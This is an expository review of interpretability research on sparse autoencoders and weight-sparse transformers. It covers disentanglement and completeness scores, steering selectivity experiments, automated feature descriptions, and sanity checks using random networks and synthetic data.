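When features outnumber neurons, limiting each neuron to one feature reduces accuracy. Elhage and colleagues note that an L1 penalty on the hidden activations of their toy model removes superposition but raises the loss, because the network drops its less important features instead of giving them overlapping directions.

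In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI measured the tradeoff between capability and interpretability in small language models. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. This makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many units.

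They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they fixed as many units as possible at their average values without letting the task loss exceed a target, and counted the remaining connections. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models with the same overall prediction loss.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. One channel is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first channel to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The second channel looks more like a disentangled factor than like a typical SAE feature, since both its positive and negative values carry meaning.

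Another circuit uses the strength of one channel to represent how deeply lists are nested. The model computes that strength by averaging over the preceding tokens, so Gao and colleagues predicted that very long lists would dilute the signal and make the model close nested lists incorrectly. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made circuits simpler but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both simplicity and predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Many neurons currently end up unused, so better training methods could recover some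 of the lost efficiency, but the team doesn't expect sparse networks to come close to the efficiency of dense ones.

Not all the units are pure either. Some units in the string circuit respond to other things in ordinary code, and in harder tasks, concepts are often spread over several units that also have other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may help the network, or that their models may be too narrow, with thousands of units per layer compared with millions in large SAEs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be interpreted individually.

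One way to avoid this drawback might be to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with layers that translate between their activations. In a preliminary test, Gao and colleagues changed the quotation-mark channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to choose the other mark.

### Whether the data must change

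Mencattini and colleagues write that reducing polysemanticity without raising the rate or the distortion requires different training data, not a different architecture or optimizer. In their conclusion, they take a milder position and call for work on all three.

In the recipe example, the best dictionary depends on the data. Suppose salt and pepper appear together without lemon in only 5% of recipes instead of 30%, and each appears alone in 17.5%. The loss of {i+j, k} rises from 0.15 to 0.40, while that of {j, k} falls from 0.40 to 0.275, so a pure dictionary now has the lower loss.

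But the stronger claim holds only if the number of latents, the rate and the distortion are all fixed, and researchers choose the first two. The experiments on hedging and sparsity suggest that they often set both too low. The claim also applies only to the best possible SAEs, so a better architecture or better training could make a weaker SAE purer without more latents, a higher rate or more distortion. Even where purity involves a tradeoff, it can be small, as with the slightly worse reconstruction of Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE.

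Changing the data also has difficulties, and Mencattini and colleagues have not tried it on a language model. To collect recipes with pepper but no salt, someone has to know already that the two concepts are worth separating. The method therefore needs the list of factors that dictionary learning was supposed to make unnecessary. New data for the SAE also can't help if the network has already merged the two concepts into one direction, as Elhage and colleagues' toy model did with features that always occurred together. The network itself would then have to learn from different data.

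## Testing separation against known concepts

Researchers who have a list of concepts can check directly whether a code separates them. Disentanglement researchers have long done this with data like dSprites and have developed several scores for it. These scores often disagree when researchers apply them to SAEs. Some depend on how many concepts each latent responds to, and others on how many latents represent each concept.

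### Scores for latents and scores for factors

The best-known set of scores comes from Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. For each factor, they train a small model, called a regressor, to predict the factor's value from all the latents. They then measure how much each latent contributes to the prediction, which in a linear regressor is the size of the latent's weight. These importances, Rᵢⱼ, form a table with a row for each latent i and a column for each factor j.

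To score a latent, divide its row by the row's total, which gives shares Pᵢⱼ that sum to 1. With K factors, the latent's disentanglement is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ / log K.

A latent's score is 1 if it helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it is equally important for all of them. The overall score averages these scores, weighting each latent by its total importance, so dead latents have almost no effect.

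To score a factor, divide its column by the column's total instead, which gives shares Qᵢⱼ. With L latents, the factor's completeness is

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log Qᵢⱼ / log L.

Completeness is 1 if only one latent contributes to the prediction and 0 if all latents contribute equally. The third score, informativeness, measures prediction accuracy. High disentanglement corresponds to the looser sense of "disentangled" used here, while the stricter sense also requires high completeness.

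Eastwood and Williams tested the scores on pictures of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three color values. A β-VAE with ten latents scored 0.90 for disentanglement and 0.76 for completeness when the regressor was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. With a linear regressor, the same code scored 0.66 and 0.59, so the scores depend on the regressor as well as the code. Completeness was lower partly because one of the viewing angles covers a full circle, and every model they tested used several latents for it.

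The mutual information gap (MIG) is another score for factors. It uses mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For factor k,

MIGₖ = (I(z₁; k) − I(z₂; k)) / H(k),

where z₁ and z₂ are the two latents with the most information about the factor, and H(k) is the factor's entropy. The gap is large only if one latent is far more informative than every other.

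The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) also scores each factor separately. It finds the latent that correlates best with each factor and averages these correlations. Many papers require a different latent for each factor.

As *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) points out, several of these scores start from the same kind of table and typically compare its largest entries along either the rows or the columns. A code can easily score well on one comparison and badly on the other.

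### Forty latents for four concepts

Suppose there are 4 concepts and 40 latents, and each concept has 10 latents of its own, all equally important. Every row of the table then has one nonzero entry, so disentanglement is 1. Every column has 10 nonzero entries, each with a share of 0.1, so completeness is 1 − log 10 / log 40, or 0.38. The two most informative latents for each concept are tied, so the MIG is 0.

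Two codes fit this description. The ten latents might be copies that all fire whenever the concept is present, or they might divide the concept's cases, as happens when an SAE splits a feature, with each firing in a different tenth. The MCC is 1 for the copies, because any one of them correlates perfectly with the concept. It is only 0.23 for the split latents if each concept is present in half the inputs.

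| Score | Calculated for each | High if | Copies | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | Latent | The latent predicts one factor | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual information ratio | Latent | The latent responds to one factor | High | High |
| Completeness | Factor | One latent does the predicting | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| MIG | Factor | One latent is far ahead of the rest | 0 | 0 |
| MCC | Factor | Some latent follows the factor closely | 1 | 0.23 |

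The MIG penalizes sharing a factor across latents especially heavily. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024) note in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* that it drops to zero when as few as two latents share a factor, so it can't distinguish two latents from a larger number. Completeness can make that distinction, and would be 0.81 with two latents per concept instead of ten.

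But completeness also depends on the size of the dictionary. Adding 3,960 dead latents to the example increases L to 4,000, which raises completeness from 0.38 to 0.72 even though each concept still has the same ten latents. Comparing the completeness of SAEs of different sizes is therefore risky.

The mutual information ratio does not penalize duplicate neurons. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* introduced it because the paper's theory predicts neurons that respond to single factors but does not limit how many neurons can represent each factor. Four copies of a neuron, each with half the activity, together use the same total energy as the original. The paper also notes that some factors, such as a location in space, have more than one dimension and so need several neurons.

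### A fault or a different goal?

SAEs also do badly on the MIG in practice. *AlignSAE* (2025) reports that a standard SAE has a MIG of 0.000 on six concepts and 0.004 on twenty relations. The paper treats the zero as expected, since SAE training does not reward putting a concept into exactly one latent. Training with concept labels raised the scores to 0.173 and 0.035, which are still low.

Codes for dense factors can show the same pattern. In experiments by Rasal and colleagues on scenes with six factors, a standard diffusion autoencoder averaged 0.83 for disentanglement and 0.22 for MIG. Changing how its loss weighted different noise levels raised the scores to 0.93 and 0.40.

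Whether a low score on the factor side is a fault depends on what the code is for. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such metrics, reports an argument that having one latent per factor matters less in practice than the other properties. Bianchi, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Disentanglement and Compositionality of Letter Identity and Letter Position*, chose the mutual information ratio over the MIG for this reason. They wanted to know whether β-VAEs trained on pictures of letter strings could handle new combinations of letters and positions, and several neurons with the same information would not get in the way of that. (The models separated a word's horizontal and vertical location in the picture, but not which letter it contained from where in the word the letter stood.)

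Someone who only wants to label latents can accept all forty in the example, since each stands for one concept. But low completeness is a fault for someone who wants to use a latent to detect or control a concept. If a concept's ten latents are copies, watching one is enough to detect the concept, but switching it off requires finding all ten. If the concept is split among the ten, a monitor that watches only one misses 90% of the cases.

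Sometimes a low score reflects only how the list of concepts is written. Suppose each text belongs to one of four equally common domains, and the SAE has one latent that perfectly detects each domain. If the list has a single entry, "domain", with four possible values, the four latents are equally informative about it and the MIG is 0. If the list instead has a yes-or-no entry for each domain, the same latents score 0.85. Entries with several values suit a code with a few dense variables, while yes-or-no entries suit a code with many sparse features.

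A high disentanglement score doesn't establish monosemanticity either. If the list of known concepts includes cats but not cars, a neuron that responds to both can score 1. Conversely, a monosemantic latent that responds only to hearts in the upper left corner of a dSprites picture scores only 0.32 if it is equally important for predicting shape and both coordinates.

### Scores that mislead

Even with a complete list, a score can be high for a bad code. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested the common scores on codes built by hand instead of trained, so the right answer was known. Every score failed in at least one common situation.

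Correlation between factors can make these scores misleading. Suppose two latents hold 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂. If the factors z₁ and z₂ are independent and have equal variance, the MCC is 0.89. If their correlation is 0.95, the MCC rises to 0.99, although the latents mix the factors just as much. Correlation can also lower the disentanglement score of a good code.

A disentanglement score can also fail to detect missing factors. A code that had lost nine out of ten factors still got a perfect score, because whatever remained was separate. Informativeness on the lost factors would normally reveal this, which is a good reason to report the scores together. But some omissions are harmless. In a circuit, voltage equals current times resistance, so a code that contains current and resistance also contains all the information about voltage. Joshi and colleagues found that no existing score distinguishes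 harmless omissions like this from harmful ones.

Larger dictionaries also produce higher correlations by chance. Joshi and colleagues found that, for a code unrelated to the data, the MCC grows roughly as √(2 log m / n), where m is the number of latents and n the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, that is about 0.09 for 40 latents and 0.15 for 65,536. With only 100 examples, the larger dictionary would reach about 0.47. Papers that report an MCC for an SAE should therefore also report one for a random SAE.

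### Four concepts in generated sentences

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied these scores to language models and checked whether the scores predict the effects of steering. They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labelled active, present, positive and science.

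The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. The team could also set the correlation between two values in the training data, usually science and positive sentiment, from 0 to 1. The test sentences did not have this correlation, so a latent that had merged the two values would score lower.

The researchers took activations from the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and used them to train ReLU and TopK SAEs, SpaDE, and sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between the activation vectors of two sentences. They also tested public SAEs trained on ordinary text. For comparison, they used a random SAE, each model's own neurons, and linear probes trained on the labels. Each probe identified its own concept almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the others, so both models represent the four concepts in separable directions.

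The probes had clearly higher MCCs than every SAE unless the training correlation was very high. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people who know which concepts they want should use supervised methods. The best SAEs were the sparse shift autoencoders and the TopK SAEs. The public SAEs did about as well as the best of those trained on the generated sentences, so training on a narrow dataset isn't necessary. Scores for probes and SpaDE were stable up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell, while scores for the sparse shift autoencoders stayed stable even when the two values always occurred together.

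The SAEs seem to have fallen short on the MCC because their completeness was low. Disentanglement and informativeness were high for every kind of SAE. Most latents responded to only one of the four concepts, but most concepts were spread across many latents, much as in the 40-latent example. To measure the spread, the team trained probes that could use only k latents. For most SAEs, the probes improved little beyond about ten latents, but for ReLU SAEs they were still improving at 50.

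### Steering the best latent

From these results, Mueller and colleagues predicted that if each latent responds to one concept, steering it should not disturb other concepts. The likely failure would be a weak effect on the intended concept, because the other latents for that concept would stay unchanged.

To test this, they took the latent that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times the highest value it had reached in training. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. A latent's selectivity is the size of the change for its own concept value, divided by the total size of the changes for the values of the other three concepts.

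Steering the latents did increase their own concepts. For example, after the words "Once upon a time," steering a science latent in Gemma-2-2B produced a story about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. But steering also changed the other concepts, often by a lot. The table gives the average selectivity.

| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
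| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

For a sentiment latent, the other three concepts have eight values in all. If steering it changed everything equally, its selectivity would be 1/8, or about 0.13. A selectivity of 0.3 is better, but the average unwanted change is still about 40% as large as the intended one. At 0.84, the best average in the table, it is about 15% as large.

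The ReLU results may be unusually bad because these SAEs were hardly sparse. On Pythia-70M, more than 40% of their latents were active on a typical input, compared with about 2% in the TopK SAEs. This doesn't explain the sparse shift autoencoders' results, since only about 1% of their latents were active. Some individual latents were much more selective than the average, with scores up to 1.29.

Mueller and colleagues may have steered the wrong latents. A 2025 paper by Arad and colleagues reported that the latents that best detect a concept in the input are almost never the ones that best control it in the output. Mueller's team therefore repeated the experiment with the latents estimated to influence the probes most. These latents had larger effects but were generally slightly less selective.

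More likely, the correlational scores and steering test different halves of the SAE. The scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Steering adds the latent's decoder direction to the activation vector, and that direction may affect several concepts in later layers. The absorbing latent for "short" showed a similar mismatch, since its direction also supplied the model with the information that the word starts with S.

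### Disjoint but not independent

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether the effects of two latents interact. They call two latents disjoint if the effect of steering both equals the sum of the effects of steering each alone. They call two concepts independent if steering one leaves the other unchanged.

Suppose steering a "science" latent raises the log-odds of science by 4 and of positive sentiment by 1.5, while steering a "positive" latent raises them by 1 and 3, respectively. If steering both raises them by 5 and 4.5, the latents are disjoint because their effects add. But the concepts are not independent, since each latent changes both.

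The team steered pairs of latents at five strengths and compared the resulting changes with the sums of the changes from steering each latent alone. The sums explained at least 98% of the variance in every case, even for SAEs trained on highly correlated concepts. The unwanted effects of steering therefore can't come from interactions between latents.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that a lack of interaction between two features is not enough to show that they control separate things. The test also does not seem to establish their claim that disjoint latents act on non-overlapping subspaces. An SAE's decoder is linear, so steering two latents adds exactly the sum of their two changes to the activation vector. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, the effects will add up for any two directions, even nearly identical ones.

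The study has other limits. Its sentences are much simpler than real text, its four concepts are all categories rather than continuous quantities, and it uses probes as a proxy for what the model would write. If anything, these limits should have made separation easier, because the latents had to separate only four concepts, all known to the team.

### A supervised dictionary for one task

People chose the labels for the generated sentences, and a model may not use those concepts when it processes the text. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) tried to avoid this problem by choosing a task whose mechanism researchers had already worked out. In this task, GPT-2 Small can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that the model relies on three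 attributes: the name that appears once (Mary), the name that appears twice (John), and which of the two comes first.

Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary from these labels. The direction for each attribute value is the average activation vector over all prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts. They reconstructed a prompt's activation vector by adding one direction for each of the three attributes to the overall average. To change Mary to Alice, they subtracted the direction for Mary and added the one for Alice.

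This dictionary shows what is achievable when the concepts are known, so it gives SAEs something to be compared with. The team used three tests:

- whether the model can still do the task with reconstructions in place of the real activations, and whether it fails when they remove what the reconstructions contain;
- whether editing a few latents changes one attribute and leaves the rest alone;
- whether the latents have descriptions that fit their role in the task.

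The editing test lets an algorithm change whichever latents bring the activation vector closest to that of a real prompt with the other name, so an SAE doesn't need one latent per name. In the main comparison, the algorithm could change two latents, usually by removing one and adding another. An edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next word as it would with the real prompt's activation vector swapped in.

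An SAE could pass this test without separating the three attributes. With about 100,000 latents, it could be a local code, in which each combination of attributes has its own latent, and make each edit by exchanging one latent for another. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit replaced. Exchanging a combination latent replaces the whole reconstruction, whereas an edit with the supervised dictionary replaces only the part for one attribute.

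Ordinary ReLU SAEs trained on prompts from the task reconstructed the activations well but were much worse than the supervised dictionary at editing. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, did better. TopK SAEs did best and were competitive with the supervised dictionary, especially when the algorithm could select latents without relying on their descriptions. ReLU SAEs trained on general web text were worse at both reconstruction and editing than those trained on the task prompts.

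These results are more encouraging than the steering results of Mueller and colleagues, but the conditions were more favorable. The best SAEs were trained only on prompts from the task, and the team limited them to exactly three active latents because it knew there were three attributes. The edits were also gentler, using latent strengths from real prompts rather than setting a latent to five times its maximum.

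The approach takes a lot of work for each task, and its results depend heavily on the choice of attributes. Makelov and colleagues tried other sets of attributes and found none that worked better. Even here, the evaluation of the SAEs could only be as good as the list of attributes they were compared with, and a task with a fixed sentence template has an unusually short list.

### Larger benchmarks

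RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether a method can change one fact a model associates with an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its continent. Chaudhary and Geiger used it that year to test four public SAEs for GPT-2 Small. The SAEs struggled to match the model's plain neurons, and none performed nearly as well as directions learned with labels.

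AxBench, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tests detection and steering, one concept at a time. SAEs were not competitive at either. Prompting the model was the best way to steer it. One of the best detection methods took the average activation vector of texts with the concept and subtracted that of texts without it, which is nearly how Makelov and colleagues built their supervised directions. Mueller and colleagues read this work as evidence that SAEs are generally worse than simple supervised methods at representing and controlling known concepts.

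That seems right for concepts that people can name in advance and collect examples of. It reveals little about features like "pone" that nobody would have listed. Makelov and colleagues also object that the concepts in such benchmarks may make sense to people without matching what the model computes. An SAE could then score lower because it describes the model correctly.

Tests that allow an SAE only one latent per concept also put it at a disadvantage, because concepts are often spread over several latents. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used a more lenient comparison on SAEs for image models, matching each human-annotated concept to a group of latents. This consistently did better than matching each concept to one latent. To check the matches, they change a single attribute in a picture and test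 whether the matched latents respond in the expected direction while the others stay unchanged.

Using groups of latents fits what the completeness scores suggest about SAEs, but choosing a group requires labels. The more latents a group may contain, the more it resembles an ordinary probe trained on the SAE's code, so a good score is weaker evidence that the SAE separated the concept by itself.

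## Naming and scoring features when no labels exist

There is no list of true factors for a language model, because nobody recorded the variables behind each sentence in its training text. Researchers therefore name a dictionary's latents only after training it, and each name is a hypothesis they still have to test.

### Writing a description and testing it

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, automated both naming and scoring. Their program runs a network on ten million tokens of web text and records where each latent is active. It then shows a language model 40 snippets that activate the latent, with the activating tokens marked, and the model writes a short description.

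For example, one latent was active on snippets containing "will return to", "circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The model described it as responding to prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. In a test that Paulo and colleagues call detection, a language model reads the description and new snippets, such as one about going back and one about frozen pizzas, and predicts which ones activate the latent. In a related test, fuzzing, the snippets have marked tokens, and the model judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

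In an older test, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, a model predicts how strongly a unit fires on every token. Detection costs about a sixth as much as the cheapest version of that test. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 descriptions. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for the older test and 0.59 for detection, so automatic scores are a usable but rough substitute for human judgment.

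If the model sees only the snippets that activate a feature most strongly, it writes a narrow description that rarely fits non-activating text but misses many weaker activations. Adding snippets from the rest of the activation range helps the description cover more of the weaker activations, but can make it too broad to be useful.

A low score doesn't show that a latent is polysemantic. One latent in Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activated it had no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. In such cases, describing what a latent does to the output can work better than describing the inputs that activate it.

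### Precision and recall

A latent's precision is the proportion of its activations in which the concept is present. Its recall is the proportion of the concept's occurrences that activate it. A detection score mostly reflects precision.

Suppose 1,000 of a million snippets mention a return or reversal, and two latents share the description "a return or reversal". The test for each latent uses 100 snippets that activate it and 100 random snippets that don't, and the model applies the description without mistakes.

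| | Latent with high recall | Latent with low recall |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets that activate it | 1,000 | 100 |
| Of these, snippets with the concept | 950 | 95 |
| Precision | 95% | 95% |
| Recall | 95% | 9.5% |
| Expected detection score | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The second latent misses 905 snippets that mention a return, but these are so rare among the non-activating snippets that a random sample of 100 will usually contain none. A high score is therefore good evidence that the description fits when the latent fires, but almost no evidence that the latent fires whenever the description fits. The absorbing "starts with S" latent, which didn't fire on "short", could easily pass this test.

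A harder test would include non-activating snippets that fit the description. Paulo and colleagues say the selection of non-activating examples needs work. Even with such a test, low recall could mean that the description is too broad rather than that the latent is faulty. If a latent responds only to suspension bridges but is labeled "bridges", it will appear to miss many examples.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

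Templeton and colleagues measured precision, which they call specificity, for four latents from Claude 3 Sonnet. They had Claude 3 Opus grade how well a description of each latent fitted about 1,000 passages that activated it.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description has nothing to do with the passage |
| 1 | It fits the passage only vaguely, or fits a part far from the activating text |
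| 2 | It fits the activating text loosely, or fits the words around it |
| 3 | It clearly fits the activating text |

Passages that strongly activated the Golden Gate Bridge latent fitted its description very well, and nearly all the strongest were references to the bridge. Passages with weaker activations got lower grades because they included references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. Activation strength might represent how confident the model is that the text is about the bridge, or how closely a related topic resembles it. Interference from overlapping directions or a slightly wrong description could also explain the weak activations. Templeton and colleagues worry less about weak activations because strong ones affect the model's behavior most.

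They found recall much harder to measure, because it is difficult to collect texts about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. In every example, the latent had a higher average activation than any other. This is good evidence that it isn't tied to the English name, but an encyclopedia's opening sentence is a very easy case, so the check doesn't measure how often the latent misses passing or indirect references.

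Researchers can also write inputs that separate competing descriptions. Another latent fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, so it might have represented Python errors or typing errors in general. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme and on division by zero, which involves no misspelling, but not on misspelled English. "Errors in code" fits all these results. When the team set the latent to a high value, the model produced an error message for correct code. They suspected that other latents represent other kinds of error, so this one probably doesn't have full recall.

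Templeton and colleagues chose the four graded latents because they were easy to describe. Random latents are a fairer sample, and their activations also fitted their descriptions significantly better than random neurons' activations fitted theirs.

### Activation distributions of latents and neurons

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared latents with neurons without writing descriptions. It used classes such as news topics and parts of speech, taken from five labelled datasets, to check whether a unit behaves differently for different kinds of text, though these classes are not a list of the model's features.

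For k classes, let fᵢ be the distribution of a unit's activations on class i, and let M be the average of these distributions. The unit's separability score is

√([H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k),

where H is entropy in bits. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if none of them overlap. With two classes, activations spread evenly from 0 to 2 for one and from 1 to 3 for the other give a score of 0.71. If the classes are equally common, the squared score is the share of the information about the class that the activation provides.

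The team tested DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma-2-2B with public SAEs. The table gives the average scores for Gemma.

| Dataset | Classes | Neurons | SAE, about 16,000 latents | SAE, about 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 4 | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 4 | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBpedia) | 14 | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
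| Named entities | 7 | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The latents scored higher than the neurons on every dataset. On DBpedia, a unit with the neurons' average score would provide about 16% of the information about the class, compared with 46% for a unit with the larger SAE's average.

However, the comparison probably makes the SAEs look better than they are. Fereidouni and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the layer's hidden state. Such coordinates generally aren't a privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect them to be meaningful. They also give a unit a perfect score of 1 whenever all its activations come from one class. A latent that fires on only one text therefore gets a perfect score, and large dictionaries are likely to contain many such latents.

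Separable activations don't make a unit monosemantic in the sense used here either. For example, a latent that always fired at strength 1 for sports, 2 for business, 3 for science and 4 for world news would get a score of 1 even though it responds to all four topics.

The team also tested practical value more directly, by trying to remove one class from the model's representation without affecting the others. The SAEs did better than the neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons when the team weakened each unit according to how likely its activation was to come from the target class, but in only 19 when the team switched the relevant units off completely. This suggests that many latents still carried information about other classes.

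### Does a purer SAE need more latents or more error?

Researchers use several scores from SAEBench, a collection of tests that Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, as stand-ins for monosemanticity. These include an automatic explanation score and sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can detect labelled concepts from only a few latents. Mencattini and colleagues audited nine of these scores using their theory that greater purity requires more active latents or a larger reconstruction error.

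They looked at pairs of SAEs in which one was more efficient, meaning it had fewer active latents, lower error, or both, and was worse on neither. They reasoned that the more efficient SAE should be less pure, and counted a violation whenever a score rated it as purer. A faithful score should have a violation rate of 0, and a random one would have a rate of 0.5.

For TopK SAEs on Gemma, the rate was 0.89 for automatic explanation and 0.35 for sparse probing. For ReLU SAEs, the rates were 0.99 and 0.71. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that none of the scores clearly tracks purity and that automatic explanation, the most resource-intensive, is the most misaligned with it.

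The theorem is about the best SAE within given limits, not about how any two SAEs compare, so this conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose one SAE has 40 active latents, an error of 0.2 and a polysemanticity of 0.1, while another has 60 active latents, an error of 0.3 and a polysemanticity of 0.3. The second is worse on all three measures. This is consistent with the theorem, which only requires that some SAE within the second one's limits be at least as pure as the first. The first SAE is itself within those limits, so it meets that requirement.

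There are also reasons to expect the more efficient SAE to be purer in some pairs. If two SAEs differ only in how many latents may be active, the one with fewer usually has more error, so the pair won't qualify. Many qualifying pairs probably differ in something else, such as dictionary size. A larger dictionary can reduce both the error and the mixing that Chanin and colleagues call hedging, although it can also increase absorption. A violation rate of 0.89 could therefore be partly correct.

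The audit does establish that the scores disagree. For the TopK SAEs, the two rates imply that automatic explanation and sparse probing give different results on at least half of the pairs about whether the more efficient SAE is purer, so they can't both be reliable measures of purity. Mencattini and colleagues describe the audit as evidence of misalignment rather than a definitive measurement of interpretability.

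### Latents from networks that learned nothing

A more informative check is to apply the same scoring to networks with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and the team scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

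The scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings, particularly with the larger models. As a control, the team also replaced each incoming token's vector with fresh noise, so that the same word no longer had a consistent representation. The scores then fell to near chance.

The control suggests that a latent can be easy to describe because it detects a single word. A random network still receives the same vector each time a word appears, and its layers preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to detect the word. One latent from an untrained network fired on "papers", and the language model described the latent as referring to written documents. But its strongest examples included "abrasive papers", so it seems to follow the word regardless of meaning.

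Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

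A latent for "papers" may well be monosemantic, so the high scores aren't necessarily wrong, but they aren't evidence that the network learned the feature or uses it. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores fail to show that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones, not that SAEs find nothing more. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer networks, so the problem may be worse in larger models.

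Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact but kept parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values. In separate versions, they froze the encoder, froze the decoder, or kept each decoder direction's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or more. They report an automatic explanation score of 0.87 for these restricted SAEs and 0.90 for fully trained ones. Sparse probing scores were also close, at 0.69 and 0.72.

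These SAEs were only partly random. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent fires, and explanation scores depend only on that. When the decoder is partly frozen, a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that start. The results are better evidence that explanation scores are insensitive to the decoder than that SAEs learn nothing.

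### Artificial data with known features

Artificial activation vectors let researchers measure precision and recall directly. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard set of such data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active at a time. Some features are much more common than others, many are correlated, and about two-thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only with its more general parent.

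Researchers trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 4,096 latents each. They chose a number smaller than the number of features because this is probably also the case for SAEs trained on language models. They matched each latent to the known feature with the most similar direction, then measured how well the latent's firing predicted that feature's presence. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, which shows that the vectors contained the information needed to do better. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision, as also happened with the first-letter latents in Gemma.

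Since these vectors are sums of feature directions, the SAEs' errors can't be due to a wrong assumption about how the network represents features. We should still expect some mixing with so few latents. The data also contain no curved features like the character count, and nobody knows how many features or how much correlation would be realistic.

Those choices can change the results a lot. Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE on 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When the features' frequencies varied widely, TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered just 7% to 9%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance.

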